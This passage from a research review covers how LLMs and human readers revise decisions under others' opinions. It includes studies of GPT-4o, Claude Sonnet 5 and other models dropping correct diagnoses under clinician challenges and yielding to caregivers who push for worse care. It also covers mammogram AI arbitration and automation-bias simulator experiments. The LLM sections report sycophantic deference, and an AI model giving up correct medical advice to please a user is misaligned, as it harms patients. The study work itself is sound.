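Lopez and colleagues also used lists that real clinicians had written for an earlier trial of ways to combine doctors and AI. Twenty-five of these lists lacked both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. With GPT-4o, the right diagnosis appeared in 482 of 500 runs without these lists and in 306 with them. Most of the drop came from one case, where the count fell from 162 of 180 runs to 4. Results did not change in three of the five cases. Real opinions can therefore have large effects too, but an average over a few cases is a poor guide to the effect on the next patient.

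### Stated doubt and majority votes

The simplest fix was to add a statement of uncertainty to the clinician's message. After a wrong list, GPT-4o then included the right diagnosis in 42.1% of cases, up from 26.8%, which recovered about half of the loss. After a complete expert list, it included the right diagnosis almost as often as before (90.8% compared with 91.7%), but ranked it first slightly less often. Adding the statement also helped with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

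In arguments, the same statement reduced GPT-4o's *h* from 97.0% to 85.4% when the clinician gave reasons and from 64.5% to 29.4% when the clinician gave none. Also describing the user as an inexperienced clinician reduced these rates further, to 75.7% and 15.8%. Besides expressing doubt, the statement included a request to analyse the case independently and not be influenced by the clinician's reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the doubt from that of the request.

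A doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis will not volunteer doubt, so a hospital would have to add the statement to every message automatically. The researchers did roughly this by adding it to both right and wrong opinions.

They also tested a majority filter, mainly to stop models from repeating a clinician's dangerous suggestions. The filter runs the model 20 times on the same input and keeps a recommendation only if it appears in more than half of the runs. Clinicians had rated how much harm each poor next step could do.

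| Clinician's suggestion | Model repeated it in at least one run | Model repeated it in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Could cause mild harm | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Could cause moderate harm | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Could cause severe harm | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Could cause death | 32.1% | 5.3% |
| Useful step from an expert | 93.6% | 73.1% |

The filter removed most of the harmful suggestions but also about a fifth of the useful ones. Models that had ignored more harmful suggestions had also ignored more useful ones. After filtering, the Gemini models kept 51% to 55% of the useful steps, while GPT-4o kept 96%.

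The table overstates how much the filter would help in ordinary use. A suggestion that appears in one run of 20 counts fully in the middle column, but a hospital that ran the model once would have only a 5% chance of seeing it. The filter can also do harm when an error is consistent. If a dangerous suggestion appears in 12 of 20 runs, a single run would have a 60% chance of including it, while the filtered answer would always include it.

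Another approach is to alter a model's internal activations so that it agrees less readily with users. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) suggests that strong or persistent alterations can occasionally make a model less likely to correct its own errors.

### The same model in different tests

All the models that Lopez and colleagues tested now have successors. Knowing how much a single model's *h* can vary between tests helps when comparing the newer models' results.

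In an early test, *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, Sayin, Minervini and colleagues gave small models a physician's answer and explanation for yes-or-no research questions. When the physician was always right, the medical model Meditron-7B scored 100% with one arrangement of the example conversations in its prompt and 2% with another. With the second arrangement, the model nearly always contradicted the physician, so it scored 93% when the physician was always wrong.

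GPT-4o varied almost as much. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) took 800 medical questions that GPT-4o and two other models had already answered correctly and challenged each right answer three times. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 308 multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Some of its tests included a physician's answer with the question.

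| What GPT-4o faced | Right answers it gave up |
|---|---|
| Hard hospital case, most plausible wrong diagnosis, five reasons | 97.0% |
| Medical question, "Chief of Medicine" objects three times | 96.2% |
| Medical question, user asks it to verify its answer three times | 16.2% |
| Exam question, a physician's wrong answer comes with the question | 3.1% |

Zhu and colleagues averaged over all four wrong options, most of which were probably easy to reject, whereas Lopez and colleagues chose the hardest alternative. In the bottom row's test, the model had no earlier answer to revise, because it received the question and the physician's opinion together. A single figure for how easily a model yields therefore means little without a description of the challenge. The 16.2% figure shows that GPT-4o changed some right answers even when nobody had proposed an alternative.

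### Titles, track records and votes

Zhu and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5, which answered 80.8% of the questions correctly without help. When shown a physician's opinion with no further information, it corrected 32.2% of its errors (*b*) and abandoned 1.6% of its right answers (*h*). When the prompt included a claim that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases, *b* rose to 69.5% and *h* to 11.1%.

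The model had few errors to correct, so the claim of a perfect record is less useful than those rates suggest. If the physician disagreed with every answer and was right whenever the model was wrong, the opinion without a track record would add about 4.9 correct answers per 100 questions. With the perfect record it would add about 4.4, because the extra harmful switches would slightly outnumber the extra corrections. For GPT-4o, which started at 71.4% accuracy, the perfect record would roughly double the gain.

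The models in this experiment were told that a physician had a good record, but they had no way to check it. Giving that physician more weight would be reasonable if the record were real. Explanations influenced the models even more than rank did. GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its errors when a medical student gave a valid explanation, compared with 36.4% when a specialist gave only an answer. But invented explanations for wrong answers also led the models to abandon about 30% of their right answers.

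*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) compared the effects of challenges from clinicians and from people with no medical training. Seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases without answer options and were then given the same wrong diagnosis from either experienced clinicians or the user's neighbours. Every model's accuracy fell more when the wrong diagnosis came from clinicians. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost an estimated 60% or so of its correct diagnoses when challenged by clinicians and 2% or 3% when challenged by neighbours. These estimates assume that its initial accuracy was similar to its accuracy in a separate run. In some of these cases the model refused to give a diagnosis, which is less dangerous than giving a wrong one.

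The two messages differed in wording as well as speaker. When Fang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5-mini with messages that were identical except for the speaker, the accuracy gap was 6.9 points, about half as large as before. Part of the apparent deference to clinicians therefore came from the wording.

They also described panels of five clinicians who disagreed. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 62.4% when one of the five supported the right diagnosis and 90.0% when four did, although the patient's symptoms and test results were the same. Following the majority is sensible if the clinicians reached their views independently, but not if they copied the first opinion in the notes.

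### Caregivers who keep asking

The neighbours' opinion had little effect after one message, but people who want a particular treatment may ask repeatedly. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated caregivers asking a model for advice over up to five turns. The caregivers were parents, pet owners and adult children of older patients, and the 450 cases came from clinical guidelines and professional references. In some conversations the caregiver kept asking for a clinically worse option, and in others they asked neutral follow-up questions.

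Among cases where the model's first neutral answer was appropriate, these shares led to inappropriate advice by the fifth turn:

| Model | Neutral questions | Caregiver wants worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5's rate of inappropriate answers rose from 7.1% at the first answer to 42.0% after one follow-up, so a one-message test would have missed most of these failures. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who spat up milk, while still listing the medical objections. The study stopped each conversation at the first inappropriate answer, so it doesn't show whether the model would have returned to the right advice later.

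The absolute failure rates may be too high, because another language model judged the advice. On a matched sample, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 46.7 points according to that model, and by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to two medical trainees. The judging model rated most of the failures as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

Mishra and colleagues told the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. In children's cases where the caregiver also had an assigned way of communicating, such as stressing practical limits, this cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%. They measured only harmful changes, so the study doesn't show whether a firmer model would also ignore a parent who keeps objecting and is right.

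### Rejecting an answer and correcting it

A clinician who spots an error can reject the model's decision or explain what is wrong with it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) compared these two responses in an audit that replayed patients' cases in stages and gave the model new test results at each stage. A separate language model judged every decision. When it first marked a decision as a serious error, the researchers copied the conversation up to that point and continued each copy with different feedback. Physicians and other clinically trained reviewers rated the results for 150 errors.

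| Result | "Reject and reconsider" | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Model fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| A new, unrelated unsafe decision followed within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A reject button alone left three-quarters of the errors uncorrected. The rejection did not show which part of the model's decision was wrong. An explanation corrected about three times as many errors, and it worked equally well in ordinary prose or a structured format.

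The increase in new unsafe decisions is harder to interpret. The reviewers found few corrections that were risky in themselves. Chen and colleagues think the model can keep applying a correction after new test results have made it outdated. Consistent with this, claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after an explanation and 13% after a bare rejection. The counting rule may also contribute, because a problem counted as new only if it was unrelated to the original error. Where that error persisted, reviewers may have attributed later problems to it.

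The audit corrected only real errors, so it measured how well feedback repairs wrong decisions but not how often a mistaken correction would make a right decision wrong. Even with accurate feedback, only 39.6% of the errors were replaced by a defensible decision and followed by no new unsafe one in the next two stages. A doctor who corrects a model would therefore need to check its advice again when new information, such as blood results, arrives.

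## Reader studies of AI in mammogram double reading and arbitration

Researchers can test AI in double reading by replacing one of the two human readers with an AI system and comparing the results with those of two human readers. Two studies from early 2026 did this and published enough detail to estimate switches in both directions. In one, a radiologist saw the first reader's marks and decided alone, and in the other, pairs of readers arbitrated.

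### How two readers and an arbiter reach a decision

ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, uses "arbitration" for a third reader settling a disagreement and "consensus" for the original two readers discussing it. Here, "arbitration" covers both, as well as panels of several readers.

A second reader finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme in which adding a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and the number of recalls from 30 to 36. That is six or seven more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Programmes use arbitration to dismiss as many false alarms as possible while dismissing few cancers.

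Even without AI, arbitration misses some cancers. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and it went to a consensus meeting unless both scored it as normal. In 697 of the 3,024 screen-detected cancers (23%), one radiologist had scored the mammogram as normal, but the meeting recalled the woman. The meetings dismissed 30,242 examinations, and doctors later found cancer in at least 394 of the women concerned, 117 of them between screens and 277 at the next screen.

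How often arbiters overrule a reader shows little without such follow-up. In a small London audit by Ramanujam, Pervez and colleagues (2025), arbitration cancelled 48 of 59 recalls by the first reader. The audit doesn't report what later happened to those 48 women, so the cancellations could be beneficial switches, harmful ones or a mixture.

Programmes that arbitrate only disagreements also depend on the second reader being willing to disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.1 million English screens. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, second readers who could see that decision agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. In Scotland, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer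 screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. Readers therefore influence each other without any AI, so a study of how they treat an AI system's opinion needs to compare that with how they treat a colleague's.

### A second reader who decides alone

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists each read all 220 cases as second readers. In a random half of the cases, the first reader was Breast-SlimView, a commercial AI system. In the other half, it was one of five other radiologists. The second reader saw boxes around the spots the first reader had marked as suspicious and could accept or dismiss these marks or add new ones.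 The second reader then made the final decision, without arbitration.

Counting each breast separately gives 1,760 readings:

| First reading | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right: cancer marked | 303 | 13 |
| Right: healthy breast left unmarked | 943 | 55 |
| Wrong: cancer missed | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong: healthy breast marked | 193 | 201 |

The second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (*b* = 47.8%) and overturned 68 of 1,314 right ones (*h* = 5.2%). That left 1,459 right final decisions, or 82.9%, matching the final accuracy Sossavi and colleagues report. Most of the gain came from cancelling false alarms. For cancers, 20 switches were beneficial and 13 were harmful. By the break-even condition, a review with these rates would lower accuracy if more than about 90% of first readings were right.

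But the table's first readings don't fit the rest of the paper. Their specificity is 71.7%, about the same as the AI's alone. Radiologists with an average specificity of 84.5% made about half of these readings, so the combined specificity should be about 78%. The table also contains 281 changed decisions, while the published agreement rate of 86.6% implies about 236. This discrepancy affects the gain in accuracy but not the final accuracy. The gain is 8.2 percentage points according to the table and about 3.7 according to the separately published accuracies.

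Those accuracies also show that the second readers did different things for the two kinds of first reader:

| | AI first: before review | AI first: final | Radiologist first: before review | Radiologist first: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The AI alone had a specificity of 71.5%. The abstract lists 79.5% as the AI's specificity, but that figure is for the final decisions after a radiologist had reviewed the AI's marks. Sossavi and colleagues had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, which led to many more false alarms. The second reader mainly removed false alarms when the first reading came from the AI, and mainly detected additional cancers when it came from a radiologist.

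### More corrections and more harm

Sossavi and colleagues estimate that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first as when a human did, after accounting for whether the first reading was correct. They conclude that second readers scrutinised the AI's opinions more closely than other human readers'.

The agreement rates suggest a less flattering interpretation. Second readers changed 19.7% of the decisions when the AI went first. Every change either corrects an error or makes one, so the net gain of 6.8 points means that about 13.3% of decisions changed for the better and 6.5% for the worse. When a radiologist went first, second readers changed only 7.2% of decisions, for a net gain of 0.5 points. The same calculation gives these rough rates:

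| First reader | *b* | *h* | Break-even starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51% | 9% | 85% |
| Radiologist | 25% | 4% | 86% |

On these estimates, second readers corrected twice as large a share of the AI's errors as of the radiologists' errors, but they also overturned twice as large a share of the AI's correct readings. The break-even points were nearly identical, so second readers were no better at choosing which of the AI's readings to change. Review helped more after the AI because the AI started at 74%, well below the break-even point, while the radiologists started just below it.

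The AI's errors may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers cancelled 63% of its false alarms on macrocalcifications (coarse, usually harmless calcium deposits), 46% of those on finer calcifications and 21% of those on benign masses. The same radiologists might therefore correct a much smaller share of the false alarms from an AI system that raised them mostly on masses.

### Telling the second reader who went first

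In a random half of the cases, Sossavi and colleagues told the second reader whether the boxes came from the AI or a radiologist, and they concealed the source in the rest. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases with disclosure and 13.6% without it.

These percentages correspond to 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each, with each woman counted once per second reader. They are not values of *b*, because the denominator includes all the cases where the first reader had made no error. They also don't show how many correct readings the second readers overturned. But disclosure raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 42%, equivalent to an accuracy of roughly 85% instead of 80%, so any extra harmful switches must have been fewer than the extra corrections.

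The abstract attributes the increase to disclosing that the first reader was AI. But the two groups of 440 cover all the readings, including those where a radiologist went first, so the benefit could have come from either kind of disclosure or both. Before the study, the second readers received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which is easier to use if they know which marks are the AI's. Knowing that a mark came from a colleague might also have made them more willing to accept it. Separate results for the two kinds of first reader would show which explanation is right.

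A hospital that wanted to reproduce the result would probably have to provide the summary too, because an "AI" label is little help to a radiologist who has no idea what the AI gets wrong.

### Thirteen cancers marked and dismissed

Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked as first reader, about 8% of the cancers it had marked in these cases. When the first reader was a radiologist, second readers dismissed no correctly marked cancers.

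Without those 13 dismissals, sensitivity after an AI reading would have been about 92% instead of 85.2%, compared with 90.7% after a radiologist's reading. The AI and radiologist together therefore marked enough cancers to match two radiologists, but fell short because the second reader dismissed some of them.

Prejudice against AI does not easily explain the dismissals, since seven occurred with disclosure and six without it. If the label had caused them, far more should have occurred with disclosure. However, radiologists may have guessed the source of some concealed boxes, since a box around an obviously harmless calcium deposit could reveal that the AI had drawn it. The false alarms could also have contributed directly, because a reader who has just rejected several bad marks may give the next one less attention. In one example from Sossavi and colleagues, the AI marked a real cancer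 in the right breast and a harmless spot in the left, and the second reader dismissed the cancer.

The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Sossavi and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence for each mark, which might keep readers from dismissing a faint cancer as another false alarm, but they did not test this.

### When a pair of readers arbitrates

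In many programmes, the second reader's decision isn't final. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when arbiters choose between a human reader and an AI system. They analysed mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. The human arm used the first and second readers' original decisions, while the AI arm replaced the second reader with a Google system.

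One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every recall. Under these rules, 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, carried out 8,732 arbitrations. They looked at the current and any earlier mammograms, then saw the original readers' notes or, in the AI arm, the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes. They knew which arm a case belonged to because the boxes appeared on the images.

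Warren and colleagues counted a woman as a positive case if doctors diagnosed breast cancer within 39 months of the mammogram. Positive cases therefore include interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen three years later, which is why overall sensitivity is only about 50%. In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two readers wanted to recall the woman.

| | Human arm: before | Human arm: after | AI arm: before | AI arm: after |
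|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, all 723 positive cases | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

After arbitration, the AI arm was at least as good as the human arm within the study's margin of five percentage points. It halved the number of initial human readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283.

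The AI arm mostly failed to find cancers earlier. It had recalled about 70 more positive cases than the human arm before arbitration, but the difference fell to about nine afterwards. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had simulated the same AI as a second reader without modelling the arbiters' decisions, and estimated that it would raise detection by 17.7% to 20.2%, depending on the centre's rules. Warren and colleagues' figures imply a similar gain of 17% before arbitration but less than 3% after it. A simulation that leaves out the arbiters can therefore greatly overstate the gain from an AI reader.

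### What arbitration gains for each case it drops

Arbitration can only cancel recalls in this study, because nobody arbitrated a case that neither reader wanted to recall. Every beneficial switch is therefore a cancelled false recall, and every harmful switch is a positive case that the arbiters dropped. The published percentages give approximate counts:

| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| False recalls cancelled | 2,330 | 3,860 |
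| Positive cases dropped | 56 | 117 |
| False recalls cancelled per positive case dropped | 42 | 33 |

The Dutch radiologists' thresholds described earlier imply that a missed cancer is as bad as 14 to 33 false alarms. By that standard, arbitration's benefit equals its harm in the AI arm at the upper end of the range and exceeds it in every other case. This comparison is biased against arbitration because it assumes that every woman whose recall the arbiters cancelled had a cancer that tests would have found at the time.

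The human arm also shows how much arbitration varies between pairs of readers. All 352 screen-detected cancers had led to a recall in the original programme, but when new pairs arbitrated the same cases under the same rules, they decided against recall for about 26 of them. The arbiters in the AI arm did so for about 24, so replacing the second reader with AI made little difference to how many screen-detected cancers were lost at arbitration.

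### Being right for the wrong reason

In the AI arm, the arbiters decided not to recall 117 positive cases. The AI had recalled 93 of them, and only the first human reader had recalled the other 24. Of the 93, 13 were screen-detected cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were cancers found at the next screen.

To see whether the AI had identified the cancer itself, Warren and colleagues compared its boxes with locations drawn by experts who knew where each cancer was or later appeared:

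| AI's marks in the 93 overruled cases | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other marks | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other marks elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not on another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |
| Location of the cancer not recorded | 9 |

In the 36 cases in the fourth row, the AI was right to recall the woman but marked the wrong place. For example, it might have marked a harmless cyst in the left breast of a woman who had a small tumour in the right. The arbiters would then have correctly judged the cyst harmless and cancelled the recall. At the case level, this counts as a harmful switch because the woman had cancer. But the arbiters were right to reject the AI's mark, and their mistake, if the tumour was visible, was to miss it elsewhere.

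A recall might still have helped some of these women, because further tests sometimes find a cancer away from the spot that prompted them. The tests could also have shown nothing wrong with the cyst and left the woman falsely reassured. Counting all 36 as harmful switches therefore overstates the harm from overruling the AI, but leaving them all out might understate it. Kelly and colleagues found the same problem in the AI's recalls before any arbitration. The AI had marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it recalled.

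The 48 cases in the first three rows are closer to plain harmful switches, but even there the arbiters may have had no visible sign of cancer to act on. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. They found no visible sign of cancer in 82 of them (69%), even though they knew that every woman had developed it. An AI system might detect a pattern in such an image, but an arbiter who sees only a box around normal-looking tissue has no obvious way to confirm it.

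### Could the arbiters tell good recalls from bad ones?

The arbiters overruled 2,307 (74%) of the AI's 3,124 recalls of healthy women. The AI's published sensitivities imply that it also recalled about 105 women with interval or next-round cancers, and the arbiters overruled 80 (about 76%) of those recalls. They overruled only about 4% of its recalls of women with screen-detected cancers.

The arbiters rarely dismissed cancers that human readers had already found. But they dismissed the AI's recalls of women later diagnosed with cancer as often as its recalls of healthy women, so any difference they saw between these two groups did not affect their decisions.

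Arbiters could look at earlier mammograms when these existed, but the AI did not process them. Three-quarters of the 93 overruled cases had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so comparing images probably helped arbiters cancel many false recalls, but it may also have led them to dismiss slow-growing cancers.

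Wrongly placed boxes may also have contributed. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 such boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all positive cases. The arbiters said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases and in 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. The system showed no scores, so a strong suspicion and a borderline one looked the same.

Arbiters may also have given less weight to the AI than to a colleague. They cancelled a larger share of false recalls in the AI arm than in the human arm (about 73% compared with 60%) and a larger share of correct ones (25% compared with 14%). This resembles the pattern in Sossavi and colleagues' study, where second readers changed more of the AI's decisions in both directions. But the AI's recalls included many more cancers that people find hard to see, so the difference doesn't prove that arbiters distrusted the AI.

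Combining the two designs could test whether arbiters reject the AI's correct recalls partly because they distrust it. Arbiters would see every opinion in the same format, with a random half of the source labels hidden. If they kept more of the AI's correct recalls when the source was hidden, distrust would be part of the problem. If they rejected just as many, they would need better evidence about each mark, such as a score or a comparison with the earlier image.

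A hospital could also change the arbiters' threshold for recall. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live study at a British screening centre in which panels reviewed women whom only the AI had flagged for recall. The panels were told to recall women for subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones.

### How a test set full of cancers changes the readers

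Sossavi and colleagues' sample contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, and this affects how people read mammograms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured the effect with 758 Swedish mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists did double reading and consensus without AI, then repeated the process with AI at least six weeks later.

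| | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |

The study radiologists found many more cancers in these mammograms than the original readers had, but they also recalled about a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold for recall. The lack of earlier mammograms probably also contributed.

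With AI, the radiologists missed 39 of the 307 cancers they had found without it (*h* = 12.7% for cancers) and found 16 of the 72 they had missed (*b* = 22.2%). They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women, so overall accuracy rose. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, and its output seems to have moved the radiologists back towards their usual habits. Specificity in ordinary screening was already 98%, so the AI could have reduced false positives there very little.

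A similar distortion probably affected Sossavi and colleagues' results. After adjusting for how rare cancer is in ordinary screening, they estimate 168 recalls per 1,000 screens when a radiologist reads first and 208 when the AI does. In Warren and colleagues' much more representative sample, about 40 per 1,000 remained after arbitration. Readers who recall four times as many women give a second reader many more false alarms to correct, which raises the number of beneficial switches. The comparison between AI and human first readers is more reliable, because Sossavi and colleagues assigned them at random within the same set of cases.

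### Cancers that only the AI could find

Both 2026 studies define cancer partly by what human readers had previously found. Sossavi and colleagues used cancers detected at screening, so at least one person had already seen a reason to recall each woman. The sample therefore excluded any cancer that an AI system could find but people couldn't.

Warren and colleagues reduced this problem by including cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. But if the AI marked a slow-growing tumour that nobody found in that time, the study would count the AI's recall as false and the arbiters' cancellation as a beneficial switch. The opposite error is also possible, because some interval cancers start growing only after the mammogram. If the AI by chance recalled a woman who later developed such a cancer, cancelling the recall would count as a harmful switch even though she had no cancer yet.

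The human arm's perfect sensitivity for screen-detected cancers before arbitration comes from the same definition. Two human readers can both miss a cancer, but a cancer counts as screen-detected only if someone recalls the woman.

### Who built and tested the systems

AI developers took part in both studies. One of Sossavi's co-authors works for Hera-MI, which makes Breast-SlimView. Google built the AI tested by Warren and colleagues, trained the arbiters to use it, and employs several of the co-authors. Public research money funded that study.

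Google's involvement may matter most for how people interpret the 93 overruled recalls. Xi and Golden (2026) present the study for Google Research in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. They write that arbiters "mistakenly overruled" the AI in all 93 cases, and they recommend building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. They don't mention that the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the cases. With more trust in the AI, arbiters would have sent those women for tests of harmless tissue and upheld some of the 2,307 false recalls they cancelled. Clearer explanations might help more, if they let arbiters distinguish the 24 women with a single, correctly placed mark from the thousands with a mark on healthy tissue.

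## Flight-simulator experiments on pilots and automated advice

A pilot who doubts a warning can often check it against a gauge, but an arbiter looking at a box on a mammogram may have nothing better to consult. In a simulator, researchers can therefore give people wrong advice alongside the evidence that refutes it. None of the experiments below recorded a judgment before the advice appeared, so harmful switches cannot be counted. Most included a group that worked without the aid, and comparing the groups gives a rough measure of the harm.

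### Better overall but worse when the aid fails

In the late 1990s, NASA funded research on automation bias by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes five studies. In the first, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target for eight sessions of about eight minutes each. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events happened 100 times in all.

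Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so it was 94% reliable on each count and right on 88 events overall. The published averages break down like this:

| Events handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
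|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | 6.00 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions and overlooked 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of those six events. Students with the aid still did better overall because they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and only about six fewer on the other 12.

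The scoring slightly favours the students without the aid. They had no wrong instructions to follow, and their total is consistent with full marks on the six events where the aid's instructions were wrong. On the events the aid missed, pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. If the students without the aid had handled the six wrong-instruction events only as well as the ordinary ones, the aid's overall advantage would be about six points instead of five.

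Students on average thought the aid was only about 82% reliable, so excessive faith in it doesn't seem to explain their errors. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Errors also correlated negatively with the share of events on which students thought the aid had failed. This appears to mean that students who considered the aid less reliable made fewer errors, although Skitka writes that those who considered it most reliable made the fewest.

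### A second person, a label and a lesson

In the second study, 144 students did the same tasks, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Skitka tested whether a second crew member, a warning on the screen or different training would reduce errors. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and overlooked 1.85 of six events that the aid missed.

| Measure | Wrong instructions followed | Missed events overlooked |
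|---|---|---|
| Second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| The word "Verify" on every instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Training that students *must* verify, not just that they can | 3.31 compared with 3.84, not significant | No significant effect |
| The same training plus a lesson on both kinds of error | 2.59 compared with 3.84, significant | No significant effect |

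Skitka concludes that teaching people about the errors worked where telling them to verify did not. The published standard deviations support the difference between 2.59 and 3.84, but with about 32 crews in each training group, the difference between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be chance, so the lesson may have added little to the order to verify. Skitka also doesn't report whether the students who received the lesson became slower to follow correct instructions. If they did, they would have lost part of the aid's benefit.

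None of the measures helped with events the aid missed. A "Verify" label can't appear without an instruction to attach it to, and an order to check instructions gives no reason to look at the gauges between instructions. The lesson did tell students to monitor the gauges without a prompt, but they would have had to do so throughout each session. The breast-screening readers had similar trouble with cancers the AI had not marked.

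In the published version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error. But the co-pilot was not an independent reviewer, because he or she saw the aid's message when the pilot did. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. A co-pilot who read the gauges before seeing the message might have caught more errors.

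### Not looking, or looking and discounting

People might follow a wrong instruction because they never look at contrary evidence, or because they see it and give it too little weight. Reminders to check could help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

Skitka's other three studies tested these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine plane. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The other two studies used similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant, and also found no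 overall preference for the computer.

The car and nuclear scenarios did show a preference for action. In the nuclear scenario, students followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges indicated that nothing was wrong. When the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer indicated that nothing was wrong, they followed the computer in about 31%. In the earlier simulator studies, the aid's instructions were generally to act, so some of the students' errors may reflect a preference for acting over waiting.

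Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions because they don't look at the other evidence. The scenarios support this only indirectly, because the students were shown the contradiction, were told the exact reliabilities and had no distracting task. The results show that people can weigh a gauge against a computer under easy conditions, but not what people looked at in the simulator.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system after hours of training. When a fault occurred, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. To check it, participants had to click on individual readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The computer logged every reading they opened.

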